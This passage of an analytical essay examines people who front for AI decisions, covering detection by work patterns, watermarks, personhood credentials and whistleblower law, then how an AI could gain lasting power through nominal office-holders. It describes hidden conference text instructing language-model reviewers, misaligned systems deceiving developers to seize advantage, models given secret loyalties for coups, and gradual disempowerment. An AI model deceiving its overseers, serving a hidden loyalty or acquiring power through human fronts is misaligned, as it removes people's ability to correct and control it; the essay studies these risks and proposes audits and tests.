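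Work patterns can reveal a front when the text does not. If the recruiter approved 400 rejections in ten minutes, she spent 1.5 seconds on each, on average. That is strong evidence that she didn't examine the applications then, but it doesn't show that a program chose which to reject. A colleague may have chosen, or she may have read the applications the day before. An implausible volume of work is a similar sign. Companies can fake diligence, for instance by disabling the approval button for two minutes per case, so planted errors remain a better test of whether a reviewer reads anything.

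Outsiders can occasionally detect an AI by planting instructions for it to follow. In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML hid text in the papers it sent out for review, telling any language model that read them to use certain phrases. Hundreds of reviews came back with those phrases, some from people who had agreed not to use a model. This is better evidence than a style score, because hardly anyone would write the phrases by chance. It also suggests that the reviewers hadn't read their own reviews closely.

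### The record of one rejection

To reconstruct the rejection, an investigator would need at least these items, each with a time and from a system that the agent could not alter:

- the application and any other data that the program received
- the program's version, instructions and settings, and the name of whoever chose them
- the score or recommendation, as it stood before anyone edited it
- what the recruiter's screen showed, which files she opened and for how long
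- what she decided, and whether she had the authority to decide otherwise
- the letter that went out, and the account that sent it

Authority is the hardest item to establish. A button for overruling the program shows that the recruiter had nominal control, but her targets and her manager's messages may show that using it would have counted against her. The other items are mostly data that the software already handles, so keeping them should be fairly cheap.

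The Code requires less of publishers of AI-written news. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), publishers that rely on human review must document their procedures but need not record each review. An investigator could learn how a newspaper is supposed to check its articles without learning whether anyone checked a particular one.

### Proving that somebody is human

Another approach is to have people prove that they are human. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described a personhood credential, which would let people show a website that they are real without giving their name. The company World offers something similar to people who let it scan their irises. If each person can get only one credential, one operator will find it much harder to run a thousand fake accounts.

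But a human front is a real person, so the recruiter would pass, and so would the woman who spoke the chatbot's replies in the echoborg experiment. The credential can show that a human holds the account, but not who decided what the account did. Its owner could also lend it to an agent or rent it out. Strict checks might increase the demand for fronts, because an agent would need a person to get it into a humans-only website.

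### The costs of being traceable

A log that shows how long a recruiter looks at each file also lets her boss monitor her all day. The company could limit this by keeping the detailed log sealed until somebody complains and then deleting it after a fixed period. It would lose some chances to spot rubber-stamping early, but its staff would have more privacy.

Identifiers can threaten anonymous speech. A register that exposes the operator of an abusive agent could also expose a dissident whose agent posts about the government. The registrar could let people use pseudonyms and reveal their legal names only under a court order, though that offers little protection where the courts serve the government. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) objected that the Code's second draft did not address privacy in its rules on metadata. The final version encourages companies to add more information about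 a file's origin but to leave out sensitive details unless, for example, a user asks to include them. The watermarks from Anthropic and OpenAI do not identify users, so they cannot help find an anonymous dissident or fraudster.

Marks also affect people who use AI as an aid. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that translation must be marked, but grammar correction is exempt, as are communication aids for people with disabilities if they don't alter the meaning. If the applicant wrote a cover letter in Portuguese and had Claude translate it, the English version would carry a watermark because Claude chose the words, even though the ideas were the applicant's.

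Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that even using Claude to clean up a press release could mark it as AI text. Anthropic replies that light proofreading gives the watermark very little to attach to. But a writer with dyslexia may need more than light proofreading, and the resulting mark could look the same as one on a letter ghostwritten by AI. Anyone determined to hide an AI's role can run the text through a paraphraser.

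An employer or university can therefore treat a flag or watermark as grounds to question someone, for example by asking them to explain the text, but not to penalize them before they have had a chance to answer.

### When the front speaks up

The recruiter knows as well as anyone whether she made the decision. Much of what the public knows about Cigna's batch refusals came from doctors who had worked there. But a front who talks may lose her job or break a confidentiality agreement, and she has to admit signing something she had not read.

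The EU's Whistleblower Directive bans retaliation against people who learn through work that certain EU laws have been broken and report it, if they have good reason to believe the report is true. It covers contractors as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office has had a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. Once the rules for hiring systems apply, the recruiter could report that her employer documents human oversight but doesn't practise it. A tasker might count as a contractor but may not know who broke which law.

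Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers who manage the risk of severe safety incidents at the developers of the most advanced AI models. It would not help a recruiter who only uses such a model. She would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.

A doctor who reveals that she signed refusals without reading them could still have to answer to her licensing board, even if she is protected from retaliation. Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, and they often waive the fine for the first member to confess. Regulators could offer the same leniency to fronts who come forward early and did not set up the arrangement. They would still need the records to check each story, because someone in trouble for a bad decision has a reason to say the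 machine made it.

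## Could an AI gain lasting power through people who are nominally in charge?

An AI that rejects job applicants through a recruiter affects only those applicants, but one that acted through a minister, a general or the head of a large company could shape far more. Its power would be lasting if these leaders could not regain control of their decisions, even after they noticed how little they were deciding.

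Nobody has shown that any AI system has this kind of power today. Researchers have described three ways it could arise, which differ mainly in who wants the power.

| Scenario | Who wants the power | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system works through people | The AI system | It keeps the same aims for a long time, developers fail to notice, and enough people in authority do what it suggests |
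| A small group uses AI behind ordinary offices | The group | AI can replace most of the people a coup needs, it obeys the group, and nobody else has anything as good |
| Officials follow AI advice until they have little say | Nobody | The advice keeps improving, careful checking becomes a disadvantage, and nobody changes course in time |

### A system with aims of its own

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In the scenario most familiar from writing on AI risk, such a system may deceive people for a time and then act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises this scenario before setting out its own. Human fronts could supply what software lacks, such as a seat on a board or a signature that binds a company. The system might advise one person, persuade another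 and pay a third, and none of them would need to know its wider aim.

Weak versions of each step exist. AI writing assistants have shifted people's opinions, and a few people may have run errands for agents. But each case involved only one opinion or one job. To gain lasting power, a system would have to pursue one goal through many conversations and copies of itself while its developers tested it and prepared its replacement. A model with great influence over a minister would lose that influence when the ministry switched to another company's product, unless the new model happened to have the same goal.

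An AI laboratory may therefore be a more important place to look than a ministry. A system that helps to train its successor might pass its goal on, and only the researchers who approve the training could stop it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's warning that occasional misalignment in AI systems could build up and become harder to understand "until we lose control of them." The warning concerns full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

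### A coup with fewer accomplices

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers. Their coup collapsed within days, partly because conscripts heard President de Gaulle's appeal on the radio and would not follow the generals' orders. People trying to take over a country have usually needed the cooperation of thousands of others, who can refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*, that advanced AI could remove this check. They mean systems that are better than top human experts at things like military planning and hacking, and they describe three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Somebody inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would keep after other organisations started using it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to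 themselves. Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Ordinary offices could remain in place. A president might keep a full cabinet whose ministers sign whatever the president's AI staff prepare. If the AI were secretly loyal to someone else, its human fronts might not know whom they were serving, because an official who followed its advice in good faith would be carrying out the wishes of someone they had never met. In both cases, though, people would hold the power and use the AI to exercise it.

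People who use AI to seize power could lose control to it. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they could not easily use other people to keep it in check. This seems right, because a group small enough to keep a coup secret would be too small to review much of what its AI systems do. Its members could become fronts for those systems in the government they had captured.

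Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules for legitimate use, to audit models for secret loyalties, and to give several institutions access to the strongest systems. Shared access would let other institutions see and resist what any single office did.

### How advice can become control

The gradual scenario can happen without anyone plotting it. Suppose the head of a city's housing department approves or rejects each proposed repair, and an AI system starts recommending a decision on each one. She gets 80% of these decisions right on her own, while the system gets 95% right.

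If their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 23 proposals in every 100. The system is right in 19 of those cases and she is right in four, so it makes sense for her to side with the system whenever they differ, unless she has a specific reason to think it is wrong. But if she will side with it anyway, she has little reason to work out her own answer first, so she checks less.

Skill fades without practice. If after a few years she got only 60% right, the two would disagree about 41 proposals, and the system would be right about 38 of them. Deferring to it would then make even more sense, although the system had not improved. The department also stops training young surveyors, since it expects software to do their job. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment and point out that it reinforces itself, because automation looks more necessary when people have less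 training.

Then a neighbouring city abandons human review and approves repairs within a day. The council asks the director why her approvals take two weeks. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure throughout the economy, where companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to those that hand more authority to AI.

At the end she still has her title and nominal control of the budget, and she can still refuse a recommendation, but refusing has become difficult. The surveyors who could have prepared an alternative have left, the contractors plan their work around the system, and if she overrules it and a roof leaks, people will blame her.

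This might be harmless if the remaining 5% of mistakes were random. But if most of them favoured districts with better records, money would slowly move to those districts without anyone having chosen that policy, and the person whose job was to notice the shift would no longer be able to.

The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the late ones. The mammography experiment and Spatola's work on habit both support the claim that people check less. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude involved people delegating consequential tasks, though a person can delegate a task and still examine the result. On lost skill, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and some worried about losing technical depth or becoming less able to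 supervise Claude's work, but these worries don't show that their skills declined. The claim that competition will make refusal too costly is mostly a prediction.

### From one department to a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to economies, cultures and states. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without them. Companies need workers, who have received about 60% of US national income for over a century and can spend it on what they want. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, which has given even autocrats reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

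If AI does most of that work, people lose the second kind of influence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens' goodwill, and citizens have less to bargain with. Companies can meanwhile use their growing wealth to lobby for rules that let them automate more, so people who lose economic influence lose political influence too.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The housing director, who may live very comfortably, is an example of relative disempowerment.

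*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many systems, with no single defining event. That makes it hard to prevent. A company can test its model for dangerous behaviour before release, but a system that gives good advice about roofs would pass. Most prevention would have to come after release, through how organisations use the system and how people without jobs get an income.

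*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual accounts, observes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because mass unemployment or a few public disasters could lead voters to restrict AI long before officials had forgotten how to do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues have already argued that companies and AI-shaped media could weaken such a reaction, but they do not show that it would fail. Their argument establishes that there is pressure towards people losing influence, but nobody knows how strong the opposing pressures would be.

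### Who is in control at an AI laboratory?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work they hand over to AI, so they are the best-measured case of a possible shift in control. Anthropic reported Claude's share of its code in an October 2026 securities filing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives an estimate for research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, gives a figure for Google DeepMind.

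| Reported figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 | Who produced the code | Who decided what to build, and whether anybody understood the result |
| Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision | Who took the lead in a piece of work | Whether the supervisors could have changed it, and whether they ever did |
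| About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute | Whether a person took part | How much that person's part mattered |

One laboratory could report both the first and last figures, even though they sound like opposites. If an AI writes 90 of 100 equally large code changes, and people steer 78 of those and write the other ten themselves, then people have taken part in 88. Headline figures also depend heavily on how the code is counted. The Decoder's headline put Anthropic's share of AI-written code at over 90%, while The Next Web's was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

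Writing code is also a poor measure of control, since the head of an engineering company may decide what it builds without having written a line in years. The amount of code written isn't a good measure of progress either. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, has examined in a post what such a number implies for research. If half of a project's time is spent on things other than coding, even instant coding can at most double its speed. In the discussion of the post, one participant says their team tests product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before.

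Human review does not guarantee human control. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's developers review the AI-generated code. But staff at Google Cloud describe one AI-assisted change so large that "no single reviewer could grasp it all", and say that reviewing and integrating code had replaced writing it as the bottleneck. A reviewer who approved that whole change would have been a front for much of it. The team instead tried to split it into smaller pieces, as people with effective control would, though their tools made this hard.

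The 26% estimate is more relevant to control because it concerns who leads. According to Anthropic, the share had been below 1% in February. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company worries about a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that makes the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. But Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate, so it has the same weakness as an agent's explanation of its own conduct. "Under human supervision" could also describe either a researcher who reads every result or one who only glances at a summary.

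Other evidence suggests people were still doing most of the deciding in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. So handing over more work can be a sign of skill rather than inattention.

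But judgement may be shifting to AI systems too. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Odds like these led the housing director to defer. *Four views of AI automation* predicts that models will make a growing share of the decisions inside laboratories, partly by learning to imitate what the staff do now.

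Outside checks have limits. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speedup due to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

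Google's safety report found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. About seven weeks later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress. Both statements can be true if he used the term loosely, to mean AI that assists researchers rather than AI that builds its successor alone. Either way, the speed of a laboratory's research doesn't show whether people are still in control of it.

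Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." That oversight is meaningful only if the people responsible for it can stop the self-improvement.

### Do fronts help or hinder?

Anyone who helps an AI gain power could expose the plot by talking, changing sides or making a mistake. If 200 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 87%. The AI would also have to rely on people who may not turn up, as happened when Reece Rogers never delivered the flowers despite ten messages.

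But the same arithmetic explains why Davidson and colleagues are worried. If AI systems replace most of the accomplices and only ten people know, the chance of exposure falls to about 10%. People who do not know what they are part of are less likely to expose it, although they may become suspicious, ask a colleague or quit. In the gradual scenario there is no secret to expose, and most people who heard the housing director describe her working day would think she was being efficient.

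AI systems can also expose or hinder a plot. They leave logs, as Everett's mayor discovered, and a well-trained model may refuse an illegal order. A group that replaced its soldiers with such models might find them harder to corrupt than people. That depends on who trains the models and whether outsiders can check the training, so the audits are still needed.

Another objection is that the people who are supposed to have legal authority can always take it back. A board can dismiss an executive, a ministry can cancel a contract, and a court can undo a decision, as a judge did after DOGE took over the humanities agency's grants. An AI system cannot hold the office it works through. This is a serious obstacle for an adviser with secret aims, because a single discovery could end years of influence.

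Authority over an AI system only matters if people are able to exercise it, though. The judge in the humanities case could return the decision to an agency that still knew how to judge grants. But if nobody in a city can assess a roof any more, a council that switches the software off will soon have to switch it back on. The operator of MJ Rathbun left the agent running after its attack, despite not depending on it.

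Institutions also already rely on expert advice. A health minister cannot check an epidemiologist's model, and most company directors could not redo an audit. Ministers have followed their civil servants' advice for generations without anyone concluding that elections no longer matter. On this view, an AI adviser is another expert, and often a better one.

That is a good objection to the idea that following advice is itself a loss of control, but it is less convincing when the advice comes from a few AI models used everywhere. Human experts trained in different places tend to make different mistakes, and they argue in public. They also live in the society they advise on, and a minister can dismiss one and hire a rival. Copies of one model could all share the same bias. Organisations could restore some of the variety by consulting competing models and keeping a few people who can do the work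 unaided, but both cost money that competition discourages them from spending.

On balance, fronts seem to hinder a misaligned system as long as it needs many of them and has something to hide. A human group planning a coup is dangerous because it needs fewer people than before and can leave existing offices in place, which makes the result look normal. Fronts fit the gradual scenario best, because the official with the title has no reason to blow the whistle, and as long as she signs, others have little reason to ask who is deciding.

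### Observations that would favour each side

An institution could test how much it depends on its AI adviser by switching it off for a week. If the staff work more slowly but still make sound decisions, they have kept the skills they would need to take back control. If they cannot function, the sceptics' point about legal authority is much weaker. Repeating the test every year would show whether dependence was growing.

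It would also help to plant errors regularly in the AI's work and measure how many the officials reviewing it catch. A steady catch rate would count against the gradual scenario, while a falling one would support it, especially if officials who caught mistakes had worse careers than those who approved everything quickly. It matters just as much whether objections change anything. If researchers at a laboratory turn down a model's proposed direction and the work changes as a result, they are in fact supervising the model.

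To support the scenario in which a system has its own aims, investigators would need to find the same unwanted preference in separate conversations and in successive models, along with attempts to hide it. Repeated independent audits that found nothing would favour the sceptics, provided the auditors had shown that they could detect a deliberately planted preference. The same kind of test would be relevant to secret loyalties. The warning signs of coups more generally would be legal and political, such as a leader who has sole control of the strongest systems, or who replaces people able to refuse an order with software that only the leader can instruct.

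*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes some of these measurements for AI companies. They would track, among other things, how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls, to see whether oversight keeps pace with automation. For now, as the policy research centre CSET notes in *When AI Builds AI*, the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Their reports would be more useful if the company could not redact the most important parts.
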